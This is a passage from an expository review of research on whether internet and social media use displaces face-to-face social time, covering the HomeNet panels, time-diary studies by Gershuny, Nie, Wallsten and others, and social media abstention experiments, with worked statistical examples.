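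Finally, the pattern could be partly chance. The May 1997 survey ended the first period and began the second, so a fluke in that survey affects both. Suppose heavy and light users both average 10 on the depression scale in every survey, except that heavy users average 11 in May 1997 because more of them happen to have exams that week. Depression then appears to rise with internet use in the first period and fall with it in the second, which is what the team found. The loneliness result is harder to explain this way, because a difference between periods that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But with six outcomes, the probability that at least one would meet that 1% threshold by chance is about 6%, if the outcomes are independent.

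### The computer and television buyers

For a second study, the team advertised in Pittsburgh newspapers for households that had recently bought a computer or a television, and surveyed them three times between February 1998 and February 1999. The journal article reports on 406 people, but the book chapter reports on 446.

The researchers had planned a true experiment. They offered free internet service to a randomly chosen half of the households with new computers, and gave the other half $225 instead. Six months later, 94% of the first group had internet access, but so did 84% of the second, who had arranged it themselves. If access changes an outcome by 0.10 standard deviations, the expected difference between the groups is only

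(0.94 − 0.84) × 0.10 = 0.01

standard deviations. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many people. The team gave up on the experiment, combined the two groups with the television buyers, of whom 28% had access after six months, and compared heavier with lighter users as before.

This time heavier users' local and distant social circles grew more than those of lighter users, and so did the time they spent face to face with friends and family, their trust in people and their good moods. Stress again rose with use, though only slightly. Heavier users also became less knowledgeable about Pittsburgh and less inclined to stay there. Their telephone calls did not change. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall as participants gained access, and almost all of the decline was among adults. That fits the principle of functional equivalence if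 adults were using the internet mainly to pass an evening.

The gain in face-to-face time is the most direct sign of complementarity in the HomeNet studies, but it does not show that internet use caused the gain. The researchers related internet use during each period to changes over the same period. Somebody who makes new friends in the spring will probably both email them and go out with them, and the outings would then look like an effect of the email. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of their internet use. For participants whose use they could log, the reports matched the logs only moderately, with a correlation of 0.55 at the second survey and 0.42 at the third.

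### Whether the rich get richer

Kiesler and colleagues used this study to test two opposite predictions. The "rich get richer" hypothesis was that sociable and well-supported people gain most from the internet, because they have friends to write to and the skill to make more. The "social compensation" hypothesis was that shy or isolated people gain most, because they find company online that they lack at home, while people with good relationships may neglect those relationships for worse ones. The researchers had in mind a precedent for this last danger, in which cancer patients with emotionally supportive spouses had in some cases been worse off for joining a discussion group with other patients.

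The results supported the "rich get richer" hypothesis. Among extraverts, heavier internet use was associated with less loneliness, fewer bad moods, less time pressure and higher self-esteem, while among introverts these associations were reversed. Community involvement also rose more with use among extraverts than among introverts.

The evidence about social support is weaker than the usual summary of the study suggests. Only two outcomes depended significantly on how much support people had at the start, and one of them, computer skill, is not a social outcome. For people with more support, heavier use was associated with larger gains in computer skill and family communication. But the researchers measured more than 20 outcomes, and at the usual 5% significance level, about one in 20 would be expected to appear significant by chance alone. The study therefore provides reasonable evidence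 that extraverts did better than introverts, but only weak evidence that well-supported people did better than others.

### How a change of sample can reverse an average

The buyers were different people from the original families, so the contrast between harm in one study and benefit in the other may come from who took part. Suppose going online changes a well-supported person's contact with others by +0.10 standard deviations and everyone else's by −0.10, and that these figures never change. If 30% of a sample are well supported, the average effect is

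0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × (−0.10) = −0.04

and if 70% are well supported, it is

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × (−0.10) = +0.04

Although the internet's effect on each kind of person had not changed, someone who studied the first sample in 1996 and the second in 1998 could easily conclude that the internet had become good for people.

However, differences in support probably don't explain the contrast between the original Pittsburgh families and the buyers. The families had stronger social ties than the population as a whole, so they should have gained if the internet benefits people with more support. Unless the buyers were even better connected, the composition of the two samples can explain the contrast only through some other trait.

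The original sample also had more teenagers, more minority households and more computer novices. The evidence on age is mixed. Among the buyers, heavier use was associated with more face-to-face contact for adults than for teenagers, so a sample with more teenagers might have shown less of a gain. But teenagers seemed to do better than adults on family communication, which had declined in the original study. Inexperience is a more promising explanation, since a novice may spend a frustrating hour on something that takes a practised user five minutes. If so, the difference between the samples would partly reflect how long participants had been using the technology.

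### Tenure, calendar time and adoption cohort

People who go online in the same year form an adoption cohort. For anyone who goes online and stays there,

calendar year = year of adoption + tenure

so no two of these can be held fixed while the third varies. Say that the effect of internet use changes by t for each year of a person's tenure, by p for each calendar year as the internet itself changes, and by k for each later year of adoption, because later adopters are different people. Then

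effect = constant + t × tenure + p × calendar year + k × year of adoption

= constant + (t + p) × tenure + (p + k) × year of adoption

The data are enough to estimate the two sums in brackets but not the three separate figures. If the effect improves by 0.05 a year among the same people, either experience or changes in the internet could explain all of the improvement. Experience could also add 0.10 a year while changes in the internet subtract 0.05.

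| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes together |
|---|---|---|
| The same users in 1996 and in 1998 | Adoption cohort | Tenure and calendar time |
| 1996 adopters and 1998 adopters, each in their first year | Tenure | Calendar time and adoption cohort |
| 1995 adopters and 1996 adopters, both in 1998 | Calendar time | Tenure and adoption cohort |

Kiesler and colleagues reasoned that the internet itself had probably changed, because their original families in the later period resembled the buyers, a different sample at about the same date. Kraut and colleagues concluded that "the Internet may have become a more hospitable place over time". The resemblance supports this view, but the original families were experienced by then and fewer of the buyers were novices, so more experience online could also have produced the resemblance.

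Researchers can learn more if they assume that cohorts are alike after controlling for age, education and similar traits. That is a strong assumption for the 1990s. For *The Internet, 1995-2000*, Katz, Rice and Aspden surveyed national samples of Americans by telephone and asked internet users when they had started. People without a college degree made up 28% of those who had started by 1992 and 67% of those who started in 1999 or early 2000.

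Long-term users are also a selected group, because they exclude people who stopped using the internet. In each survey by Katz and colleagues, between 8% and 11.5% of people had used the internet and stopped. They were younger, poorer and less educated than current users, and the reason they gave most often was losing access, usually on leaving a job or college. People whose circumstances let them stay online for five years might therefore have had steadier social lives than the drop-outs, regardless of any effect of the internet.

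As a technology spreads, the makeup of the group that doesn't use it changes too. In 1995, when 8% of Americans were online, 41% of users and 37% of non-users belonged to a community organisation. By 2000, when 65% were online, the figures were 28% and 15%. The gap might have grown because the internet had become better for community life, or equally because the remaining non-users were the people least likely to join anything. By then, age, income and education predicted who was online much better than they had in 1995.

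### Later studies with new samples

A team at Michigan State University repeated much of the original design with people the first study had largely left out. In HomeNetToo, which Jackson, von Eye and Biocca describe in *The Social Impact of Internet Use*, 117 low-income adults, two thirds of them African American, received computers and internet access at home. The researchers logged their internet use for 16 months. Use did not predict any of ten measures of social involvement or six of well-being. But with 117 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed effects as small as those in the earlier studies.

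Participants in HomeNetToo spent 43 minutes a day online, far more than the early HomeNet families, but sent only about three emails a week. *The Impact of Internet use* suggests that people in low-income neighbourhoods had few friends or relatives with email to write to. The study found no harm, which counts against the idea that the internet harmed the original families because their friends were not yet online. The two results fit together better if the early harm came from talking to strangers or acquaintances instead of close friends, because the HomeNetToo participants hardly talked to anyone online.

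A larger study provides some evidence for that. According to the review by Kraut and Burke, Kraut and other colleagues surveyed 922 people from across the United States three times, starting in late 2000. Over a year, depression again increased with overall internet use, even though most Americans were now online, so the harm had not simply disappeared as the internet spread. When the researchers looked at different uses separately, depression rose among people who went online more to meet new people or talk in groups of strangers, and fell among those who communicated more with friends and family. Use for information, entertainment or shopping made no detectable difference.

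In this sample, talking with strangers online was associated with a larger increase in depression among people who started with more friends and support, perhaps because they had better company to give up. People who wrote more to friends and family became less depressed, regardless of their initial social resources. The original families may therefore have recovered because they switched from talking with strangers to talking with friends as their friends came online. But the national study is also correlational, and another factor, such as a move to a new city, could lead people both to talk with strangers online and to become depressed.

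Findings about teenagers changed in a similar way. Studies in the mid-1990s had linked the internet to fewer close friendships and weaker family ties, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Coming of Age on the Internet*. After another decade of research, which Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter reviewed, some social scientists thought the benefits might outweigh the harms.

By 2003 there were enough studies of adults and teenagers for Shklovski, Kiesler and Kraut (2006), in *The Internet and Social Interaction*, to attempt a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the estimates from many studies. The literature was hard to combine. Heavy users in Norman Nie and Lutz Erbring's 2000 survey reported less time with their families, while national surveys like those of Katz and colleagues found no loss of social contact. Averaging such results also mixes studies that compare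 different people with studies that follow the same people over time, which estimate different things.

Comparing different people at one time and following the same people over time can give different results, even within one set of data. Kraut and Burke describe an early study, carried out with the Pew Internet and American Life Project, that asked people about their contact with a particular friend or relative. At any one time, people who communicated more with that person over the internet also telephoned and saw them more. But when the researchers followed the same people over time, greater internet use was associated with a decline in visits. Close friends write, telephone and visit more than distant ones do, so the comparison at one time may largely have reflected how close people were.

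## Time diaries and the dispute over internet hours, 1999 to 2015

In February 2000, before the HomeNet researchers published their follow-up, a much larger survey seemed to confirm their first result. Nie and Erbring (2000) surveyed 4,113 people in 2,689 randomly chosen American households and concluded in *Internet and Society* that people lose touch with others as they spend more time online. Norman Nie, a Stanford political scientist, said in the press release that heavier internet use meant less time "with real human beings".

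The survey company had given every household a device for going online through the television, so Nie and Erbring analysed only the people who already had internet access. They asked these users whether the internet had changed the time they spent on various activities.

| Time spent | Increased | Unchanged | Decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| With family | 6% | 86% | 9% |
| With friends | 4% | 87% | 9% |
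| Attending events | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| Talking to friends and family by phone | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Watching television | 4% | 50% | 46% |

Most users reported no change in their time with other people. The press release emphasised regular users, who were online at least five hours a week, and reported that a quarter of them felt the internet had reduced their time with friends and family or at events. That figure mainly reflected less time on the phone, since 26% of regular users talked less on the phone, but only 13% spent less time with friends and family and 8% went to fewer events. Nie and Erbring acknowledged that people might have switched from calls to email, or that the internet might have been tying up the household's only phone line.

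The answers are weak evidence in either direction, because the question asked people to estimate what they would have done otherwise. Someone who was unsure would probably have chosen "unchanged".

In *Sociability, Interpersonal Relations, and the Internet*, Nie (2001) counted at least four academic surveys from the previous year or so that had reached starkly different conclusions. Lesnard (2005) reviewed the dispute in *Social Change, Daily Life and the Internet* and blamed much of the disagreement on method. One of his examples is Axel Franzen's study of Swiss internet users, in which people who spent more time online had fewer friends but did not spend less time with them.

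### Diaries and stylised estimates

A stylised estimate is an answer to a direct question about how much time someone usually spends on an activity, such as "How many hours a week do you spend with friends?" The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny thought researchers should not use such questions to measure time at all. In *Web-use and Net-nerds*, Gershuny (2002) pointed out that people have no running total in their heads, and no reason to keep one by the week or in a researcher's categories. Even working hours are hard to report. Most employees know their contracted hours, but often work more or less than that.

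To answer the question about friends properly, a person would have to remember every meeting in the week, decide whether lunch with a colleague counts, estimate how long each meeting lasted and add up the total while an interviewer waits. A time diary is easier because the person only writes down their activities in order and when each one began, and the researcher does the adding. Gershuny compares recounting activities in this way with a skill that children practise whenever a parent asks what they did at school.

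Stylised estimates can contain random or systematic errors. Random errors in people's guesses about their hours online will usually make the association between internet use and social life look weaker than it is. Systematic errors can create an association where none exists. Gershuny suspected that people who know a survey is about the internet exaggerate their time online and reduce their estimates of other activities to make room for it. The survey would then show displacement even if none had occurred.

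Researchers can now record people's time online instead of asking them about it. Festic, Büchi and Latzer (2021), in *How Long and What For?*, tracked the phones and computers of 923 Swiss internet users for at least 30 days, citing evidence that self-reported usage time is biased. But tracking software doesn't record who was in the room or what the person would otherwise have been doing, so a study of displacement still needs a diary or a similar record of the rest of the day.

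### The adding-up rule

A diary has a further advantage, which comes from simple arithmetic. If each minute of the day has one main activity, then

internet + television + sleep + visiting + everything else = 1,440 minutes

Suppose a researcher uses the same people and the same background traits to predict the time spent on each activity other than the internet:

minutes of activity = a + b × internet minutes + other traits

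An extra minute online leaves one minute less for all other activities combined, so the coefficients b for those activities must sum to −1. The intercepts a sum to 1,440, the number of minutes in a day. The coefficients on any background trait, such as sex, sum to zero because everyone's day is the same length.

For example, if each extra minute online goes with 0.5 fewer minutes of television, 0.3 fewer of sleep and 0.4 fewer of everything else except going out, then it must go with 0.2 more minutes of going out:

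−0.5 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −1

Because the total time in a day is fixed, a negative coefficient is the default. Suppose visiting fills 5% of the time not spent online. If extra time online reduced all other activities in proportion, visiting would have a coefficient of −0.05. A much larger negative coefficient would suggest that the internet competes with visiting in particular, and a positive one would suggest that it complements visiting.

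These interpretations depend on why the activities vary together. The coefficients sum to −1 whether the internet displaces television or people go online when there is nothing they want to watch on television.

### The British diary panel

Gershuny applied the rule to the Home-on-Line survey, which began with a random sample of 1,000 British households, chosen so that half would have a computer. Adults kept a diary for seven consecutive days in 1999, and the researchers asked them to do so again in 2000 and 2001. A full week matters because most people's days vary so much that comparing single days a year apart would mainly show the difference between, for example, a Tuesday and a Saturday.

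The survey lost many participants because the diary was burdensome to keep. In the first year, 57% of the people approached completed the questionnaire, and about 62% of those also completed a diary, so only about 35% of the intended sample completed both. Gershuny compared the people who kept diaries with those who answered only the questionnaire and found small differences, such as 14% of the diarists and 17% of the others going to the cinema in a typical week. People with busy social lives may therefore be slightly under-represented. The comparison cannot show whether people whose social lives were about to change were more likely to drop out.

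Gershuny sorted pairs of diaries, usually from consecutive years, by whether the person had used the internet in each. The table gives average minutes a day in the earlier and later diaries.

| Group | Going out | Visiting or being visited | Television, radio and video | Email and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users (116) | 30 → 39 | 44 → 47 | 157 → 142 | 0 → 18 |
| Users in neither year (622) | 34 → 35 | 54 → 51 | 167 → 169 | 0 → 0 |
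| Users in both years (79) | 38 → 39 | 46 → 38 | 133 → 129 | 21 → 29 |
| Users who stopped (42) | 40 → 36 | 49 → 52 | 146 → 153 | 15 → 0 |

For new users, the changes in going out and television were statistically significant. The calculation used for the Canadian town that gained television can also be used here, with the people who never went online as the comparison group:

going out: (39 − 30) − (35 − 34) = +8 minutes a day

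visiting: (47 − 44) − (51 − 54) = +6 minutes a day

television: (142 − 157) − (169 − 167) = −17 minutes a day

These figures suggest that new users mostly cut back on television and saw somewhat more of other people. The evidence is weaker than for the Canadian town because new users chose when to go online. They also went out less at the time of the first diary than people who stayed offline. If some of them kept that diary during an unusually quiet week, they would have gone out more in the second even without the internet.

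Gershuny also pooled all the pairs to estimate how changes in internet use were related to changes in other activities, holding paid work, housework and other computer use constant. The table compares these results with those of his cross-sectional model. The first column of figures is a benchmark, calculated from the average diary, showing what the coefficients would be if extra internet time replaced time in the listed activities in proportion to how long each took.

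| Activity | If proportional | Comparing different people | Comparing changes in the same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, personal care and meals at home | −0.63 | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| Television, radio and video | −0.16 | −0.53 | −0.43 |
| Visiting or being visited | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Going out | −0.05 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| Sport, walks and outings | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Telephone calls | −0.01 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
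| All other activities and missing time | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Total | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In both of Gershuny's models, time online displaced far more than a proportional share of television and visiting, but was associated with more going out. In the model of changes, each extra minute online went with 0.23 minutes more going out and 0.20 minutes less visiting, a net gain of 0.03 minutes of social time. People may have been meeting in pubs and restaurants instead of at one another's homes. The shift was larger among women, with 0.51 minutes more going out, which was statistically significant, and 0.46 minutes less visiting, which was not.

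Gershuny's explanation is that the internet is often a means to some other activity. Someone can use it to check cinema listings, book a table and email friends to agree on a time. If it makes going out easier, people may go out more. They may also save time on shopping and spend it with friends. A researcher who thought of the internet only as a pastime, like television, would not expect either effect.

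Gershuny's conclusion that the diaries clearly disconfirmed the predicted loss of social time is too strong. For the sample as a whole, neither the +0.23 for going out nor the −0.20 for visiting was statistically significant, although the figure for going out rose to +0.29 and became significant when he adjusted for how much people had gone out at the start. Because the visiting estimate was not significant, its margin of error was at least 0.20, so a loss of 0.40 minutes of visiting per minute online would fit the data as well as no loss. The diary also did not record who was present, so eating alone in a café counted as going out.

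Gershuny argued for using a panel on the grounds that only repeated measurements of the same people could separate the internet's effects from selection. But when he compared different people, the coefficients were much like those in his model of changes, as he noted himself. Following the same people therefore cannot explain why he did not find the negative result that Nie and Erbring reported. The difference must come from something else, such as the use of diaries, the way Gershuny classified social time, or differences between Britain and the United States.

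Gershuny also acknowledged that some people might have been "opening out to the world", and so both going online and going out more. Lesnard describes interviews with members of the same panel that give this possibility some support. In them, Ben Anderson and Karina Tracey found that people tended to reorganise their time after events at work or in their education, not after getting or losing an internet connection.

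One way to test the direction of an effect is to see whether a change in one activity is followed by a change in another. Stoneman, Partridge and Anderson (2005), in *The impact of the internet on time-use*, related changes in internet use between the first and second years of the panel to changes in other activities between the second and third. They found little evidence that the internet affected sociability in either direction. Stoneman (2008), in *Exploring Time Use*, responded directly to Gershuny with a lagged analysis that showed small negative effects on time with close friends. Lagged analysis misses any effect that occurs at once and then stays the same. If a new user starts going out more in the first month and keeps it up, the time they spend going out doesn't change between the second and third years.

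### The American diaries

Nie and his colleagues responded to criticism of their survey by collecting diaries too. To reduce the burden on respondents, they asked about only six hours of the previous day, selected at random from six blocks of time, and extrapolated from those hours to the whole day. Their research supported displacement, but the result depended on where and when people went online. *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* (Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, 2008) reports that internet use at home was associated with much less time with friends and family. Use at work was associated with less time with colleagues but made little difference to time with friends and family. Weekend use was more strongly associated with less time with friends and family than weekday use was.

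Nie and colleagues took this as support for what they call a "hydraulic" theory, in which time online comes out of time with whoever would otherwise have been around. The pattern fits that theory, but it also fits the reverse explanation, that people go online at home on a Saturday because nobody else is around.

A diary that covers a single day is especially bad at telling these apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone in a town sees friends for 120 minutes on one evening and spends 60 minutes online the next, and keeps alternating. The internet has replaced only television on the quiet evenings. A researcher who collects one day from each person will find that those who were online saw friends for 120 minutes less than those who were not, and will calculate

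(0 − 120) / (60 − 0) = −2 minutes with friends per minute online

Over a fortnight, everyone in the town has the same totals, so there is no association. Gershuny's week-long diaries removed most of this problem, but the Stanford diaries did not.

Lesnard also objected that people remember a day as a sequence, which the six-hour design broke up by asking about disconnected hours. Another objection was that the activity codes biased the results towards finding displacement. If a respondent chose socialising as the main activity and then specified that it took place by internet or email, the researchers could count it as internet time. An evening spent emailing a sister would then add to time online but not to social time.

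The best-known figure from this research comes from a June 2004 survey of 4,839 Americans aged 18 to 64. *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing* (Markoff, 2004), in the *New York Times*, reported that an hour of internet use reduced face-to-face contact with friends, co-workers and family by 23.5 minutes, or about 0.39 minutes for each minute online. Each hour online was also associated with 10 fewer minutes of television and 8.5 fewer minutes of sleep. ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time* instead attributes the whole 23.5 minutes to time with family, which would mean about 70 fewer family minutes a day for the average user, who was online for three hours. Markoff's broader description is more plausible, because Nie and colleagues had counted time with co-workers before and a third of the online time was at work.

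Whichever group the loss fell on, it is much larger than the one the economist Scott Wallsten found in the American Time Use Survey, which asks each person about one full day. In *What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?*, Wallsten (2015) analysed about 124,000 of these days from 2003 to 2011, adjusting for income, education, age, employment, day of the week and other traits. Each minute of online leisure was associated with 0.05 fewer minutes of socialising and communicating, 0.27 fewer of work, 0.12 fewer of television and films, and 0.12 fewer of personal care, which is mostly sleep.

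Under the adding-up rule, Wallsten's coefficients for the 18 major categories of activity should sum to −1, but they sum to about −1.06. The discrepancy could come from overlapping categories or from regressions that covered slightly different people. It is small compared with the coefficient for work but about the same size as the one for socialising, so the second decimal place of the socialising coefficient is not very reliable.

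Online leisure averaged about 13 minutes a day across the whole population, and about 100 minutes among people who did any. At 0.054 minutes of socialising lost per minute of online leisure, the loss would be about 5 minutes on a day with 100 minutes of online leisure, and less than a minute a day across the population.

John Robinson, who had analysed the television diaries of the 1960s, found even less. He and his colleagues compared internet users with non-users among more than 40,000 people in the same American survey, from 2003 to 2005, and found that users did not consistently socialise less. Users mainly differed in spending less time at paid work, partly because many were teenagers or had the day off. In another national survey, in 2006, people who spent more time online reported fewer visits with relatives but more with friends.

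Robinson's null result is close to Wallsten's small negative one. Wallsten notes that an earlier analysis by Robinson tested only whether users and non-users differed, and did not relate any difference to minutes online. A difference of about 5 minutes a day is small enough to depend on which internet uses a researcher includes and which other traits the analysis adjusts for. People with the day off have more time for both the internet and their friends, which can hide a small displacement effect.

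### What counts as social time

The Stanford figure, however, is about seven times Wallsten's. Both describe Americans in the same decade and come from diaries covering one day or less, so neither the country nor the use of diaries can explain the gap.

| Analysis | Diary | Social time counted | Change per extra minute online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gershuny, changes in the same people | Seven days, repeated after a year or more | Going out and visiting | +0.03 |
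| Stanford survey of 2004, as Markoff describes it | Six hours of one day | Face-to-face contact with friends, co-workers and family | −0.39 |
| Wallsten | One day | Socialising as the main activity | −0.05 |
| Robinson and colleagues | One day | Socialising as the main activity | No consistent difference between users and non-users |

The analyses differ most in what they count. A couple who watch television together are in each other's company, but their main activity is watching television. If the husband goes to another room for an hour to use the computer, his time in company and his television time each fall by 60 minutes, but his time socialising does not change. If he uses a laptop on the sofa instead, neither his time in company nor his time socialising changes.

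Time in company follows its own arithmetic:

change in company per minute online = share of online time spent in company − share of displaced time that would have been in company

Suppose people have company for 10% of their time online, and would have had company for half of the time that the internet displaced. Each hour online then changes their time with company by 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 hours, almost exactly the Stanford figure. This could happen without anyone cancelling a dinner or cutting short a conversation, if people only moved from an activity they often do near others to one they usually do alone.

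Wallsten's own results imply a loss of company much closer to the Stanford figure than his result for socialising. His coefficients for socialising, parties and cultural events come to about −0.08 together, and those for work, television and travel to about −0.49. If people would have had company for half of that work, television and travel, and were alone when online, the loss of company is already

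0.08 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.33 minutes per minute online

The assumption of a half is only a guess, but it shows that the two studies could be describing much the same behaviour.

Canadian diaries from 2005 also suggest that the definition matters. Statistics Canada's *Average time spent per day, in-person contact with others* shows that people who did not use the internet spent about 376 minutes a day alone, and those who used it for up to an hour spent about 397. After adjustment for other differences between these two groups, the gap was 26 minutes. People online for more than an hour spent about 473 minutes alone, almost 100 more than non-users before any adjustment. A measure based on company therefore shows a clear difference in Canada too, although people may go online more because they are alone.

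The different definitions of social time probably don't explain all of the disagreement, because the studies also defined internet use differently. The Stanford researchers counted email and internet use at work, whereas Wallsten excluded both, along with online games and video. An hour of email at the office takes time from different people than an hour on Facebook in the evening. The best test would apply both definitions of social time to the same diaries, with the same definition of internet use. The American Time Use Survey allows this because it records whom people were with as well as what they were doing.

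The better definition depends on the question. Time in company includes sitting in silence beside a stranger at work, so a fall in it may matter little. But socialising as a main activity leaves out most of family life, including meals, car journeys and evenings watching television together. Wallsten found that each minute of online leisure was associated with 0.07 fewer minutes of helping household members among women, and with no detectable change among men. A measure of socialising would miss a fall in time spent helping a child with homework, although that loss may well matter to the child.

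Neither the Stanford survey nor the American Time Use Survey counts online contact as social contact. In the Stanford survey, 57% of internet time went on email, instant messaging and chat rooms. Markoff reports that the researchers acknowledged they could not tell whether the internet strengthened or weakened people's relationships. In the American Time Use Survey, a Facebook message to a friend would normally count as computer use, and a text message as a telephone call. A person who switches from texting a friend to messaging her on Facebook could therefore appear to lose contact with her, even if they write to her just as often.

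Multitasking causes another problem, because the adding-up rule applies only to main activities and the American Time Use Survey records no others. If a woman reads the news on her phone while she talks to her mother, the survey counts only the one she considers her main activity. *Internet Use and Time Use* (2008) reports evidence from about 100 diary-keepers and a questionnaire survey of 1,000 people that the internet affects how much people multitask. It concludes that studies which ignore multitasking risk giving a misleading account of how the internet changes people's time. The British diary recorded simultaneous activities but not who else was present, so it could not show whether someone at a computer was also with other people.

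The time at stake was small by any of these definitions. According to *IT Use and Social/Media Time Displacement*, Americans averaged 1.2 hours a week of free time on computers and the internet in diaries from around the early 2000s, compared with 15.6 hours on television and 12.1 on social life. At the Stanford rate, 1.2 hours online would reduce time with other people by 28 minutes a week, and at Wallsten's rate it would reduce socialising by about 4 minutes. Heavy users could have lost much more than the average, and the same rates would imply far larger losses for a technology that people used for several hours a day.

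### Loneliness with social time held constant

If the internet makes people lonely by taking them away from others, then people who spend the same amount of time with others should be equally lonely however much they use it. In *Time on the Internet at home, loneliness, and life satisfaction*, Stepanikova, Nie and He (2010) used diaries and surveys of American adults from 2004 and 2005 that could test this. When they compared different people at one time, they found that those who spent more time browsing the web at home were lonelier.

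The World Economic Forum's *Is the internet making us lonely?* (2015) reports that the association between browsing and loneliness remained after researchers adjusted for time spent with friends and family. The article infers that if browsing causes loneliness, it does not do so by reducing face-to-face time. Loneliness could also lead people to browse more, or a third factor could cause both.

The inference about face-to-face time is reasonable only if the researchers measured that time well. Suppose that browsing makes people lonely entirely by keeping them from their friends, but that each diary covers one day. Such a diary can make a sociable woman look isolated because her friends were busy that day, or a recluse look sociable because his brother visited. Adjusting for time with others measured this way removes only part of the association between browsing and loneliness, and the rest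 will look like an effect of browsing that has nothing to do with company. Weekly diaries, or several days spread over a month, would make the test more convincing.

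## Social media studies: kinds of use and experiments that withdraw the service

The diary studies mostly treated time online as a single activity, whether people spent it reading the news or writing to a sister. This became harder to justify in the 2000s, when teenagers began using the internet mainly to talk, largely with friends from school and the neighbourhood. An hour online with a friend is itself human contact, and it may lead to more.

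### Messaging friends and talking to strangers

Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, tested displacement against complementarity, which they call stimulation. They reasoned that under both hypotheses, online communication changes how much time teenagers spend with their friends, which affects the quality of those friendships and, in turn, well-being. The two hypotheses differ only in whether online communication reduces or increases the time spent with friends.

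In December 2005, researchers surveyed 1,210 Dutch internet users aged 10 to 17 about instant messaging and public chatrooms. Of the respondents, 91% said they often or always used instant messaging to talk with existing friends, but only 37% said the same of chatrooms. The coefficients below are in standard deviations.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Instant messaging → time with friends | +0.15 |
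| Public chatrooms → time with friends | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Time with friends → quality of friendships | +0.32 |
| Quality of friendships → satisfaction with life | +0.16 |

Valkenburg and Peter concluded that instant messaging stimulates friendship and that chatrooms make no difference. But messaging for about 21 more hours a week (one standard deviation) was associated with an increase of only 0.25 points on a nine-point scale of how often the teenagers met their friends.

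Their data support complementarity for time with friends, but not for the quality of friendships. Multiplying the first link by the third gives the part of the association between messaging and quality that runs through time with friends, and the rest of the association was slightly negative, though not significantly so:

0.15 × 0.32 − 0.05 ≈ 0

The simple correlations are consistent with this. Teenagers who messaged more saw their friends more often, but messaging had a correlation of −0.01 with the quality of their friendships and −0.03 with their satisfaction with life, neither distinguishable from zero.

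The survey also does not show that messaging caused the extra meetings. A popular girl has more people to message and to meet. Valkenburg and Peter acknowledged that their cross-sectional data could not rule out this explanation.

Valkenburg and Peter (2007) surveyed 816 adolescents for *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being* and found that those who communicated more online had lower well-being. The direct association disappeared once they accounted for how close the adolescents were to their friends and how much they talked with strangers online. As in the later HomeNet research, the result depended on whom people talked to.

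### Browsing and interacting

On Facebook and similar services, people can also follow their friends' lives without talking to them. In *Where Does the Time Go?*, Hall, Johnson and Ross liken social media use to people-watching. They cite earlier work by Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, which found that people spend only a small part of their social media time interacting with anyone, and that heavier users spend a larger share of that time browsing.

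Functional equivalence therefore predicts that messaging on an app will compete with calls and texts, while browsing on the same app will compete with television and the rest of the web. Suppose two people each message friends for 15 minutes a day, but one spends 30 minutes on the app and the other two hours. They differ only in how long they browse, so comparing the heavy user with the light user would not measure the effect of messaging.

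Hall, Michael Kearney and Chong Xing looked for displacement in a national panel of American adults surveyed from 2009 to 2011. People who had adopted social media by 2009 reported less direct social contact in 2011, but not in 2009 or 2010. The researchers thought the 2011 result was probably spurious, since a large sample can make a trivial association statistically significant. A delayed effect is also possible, but it would have to go undetected for a year and then appear.

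In a second study, the three researchers questioned people repeatedly over five days and found that social media use did not predict fewer face-to-face conversations on the same day. A same-day comparison would not detect a friendship that faded over months. A German panel study found that people who communicated more on social networking sites reported more face-to-face communication six months later, which suggests complementarity.

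### Four weeks of diaries

Hall, Johnson and Ross then ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned daily users of social media, half of them aged 20 or under, to carry on as usual or to give it up for one, two, three or four weeks. Every evening for 28 days, participants reported how they had divided their 16 waking hours among 19 activities. The researchers followed participants' accounts to check that they stayed away as assigned.

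The final analysis covered 135 people. On days when they could use social media, they spent an average of 72 minutes on it. The table gives average minutes a day for the activities that changed significantly, and for time with close friends and family, which did not.

| Activity | Using social media | Abstaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 99 | 133 | +34 |
| Childcare | 33 | 52 | +19 |
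| Cooking and cleaning | 36 | 47 | +11 |
| Browsing the internet | 24 | 33 | +9 |
| Sleeping during the day | 38 | 47 | +9 |
| Driving | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Socialising at work or school | 29 | 22 | −7 |
| Socialising with close friends and family | 113 | 108 | −5 |

If abstainers had spread the 72 minutes over their other activities in proportion, they would have gained about 9 minutes with close friends and family, but they recorded 5 fewer. The margin of error would be about 8 minutes either way if every diary day were independent, and it is wider because one person's days resemble each other. The experiment is evidence against a large loss of socialising, but at the rate Wallsten found in American diaries, 72 minutes of social media would displace only about 4 minutes of it, which this experiment could not have detected.

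The gains in childcare and housework are less certain than those in work and browsing. Among the 69 people who spent part of the study on social media and part off it, only work and browsing rose significantly. The other gains appeared when the researchers also compared different people with each other. They had removed 31 people from the abstaining groups for failing to abstain, which partly undoes the randomisation. If parents with full days found it easier to stay off social media, the remaining abstainers would report more childcare even if abstaining had no effect.

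Some participants' impressions differed from the diaries. Of those who commented on how connected they had felt, two thirds said they had communicated more while abstaining, and one wrote of "texting friends instead of scrolling". The others missed knowing what their friends were doing. The diary had no separate category for texts and calls, so some of the extra communication participants reported may have been real.

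### How a deactivation experiment works

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay existing users to stop using a service for a time. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, used this design to study Facebook in the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Researchers have since applied it to ChatGPT.

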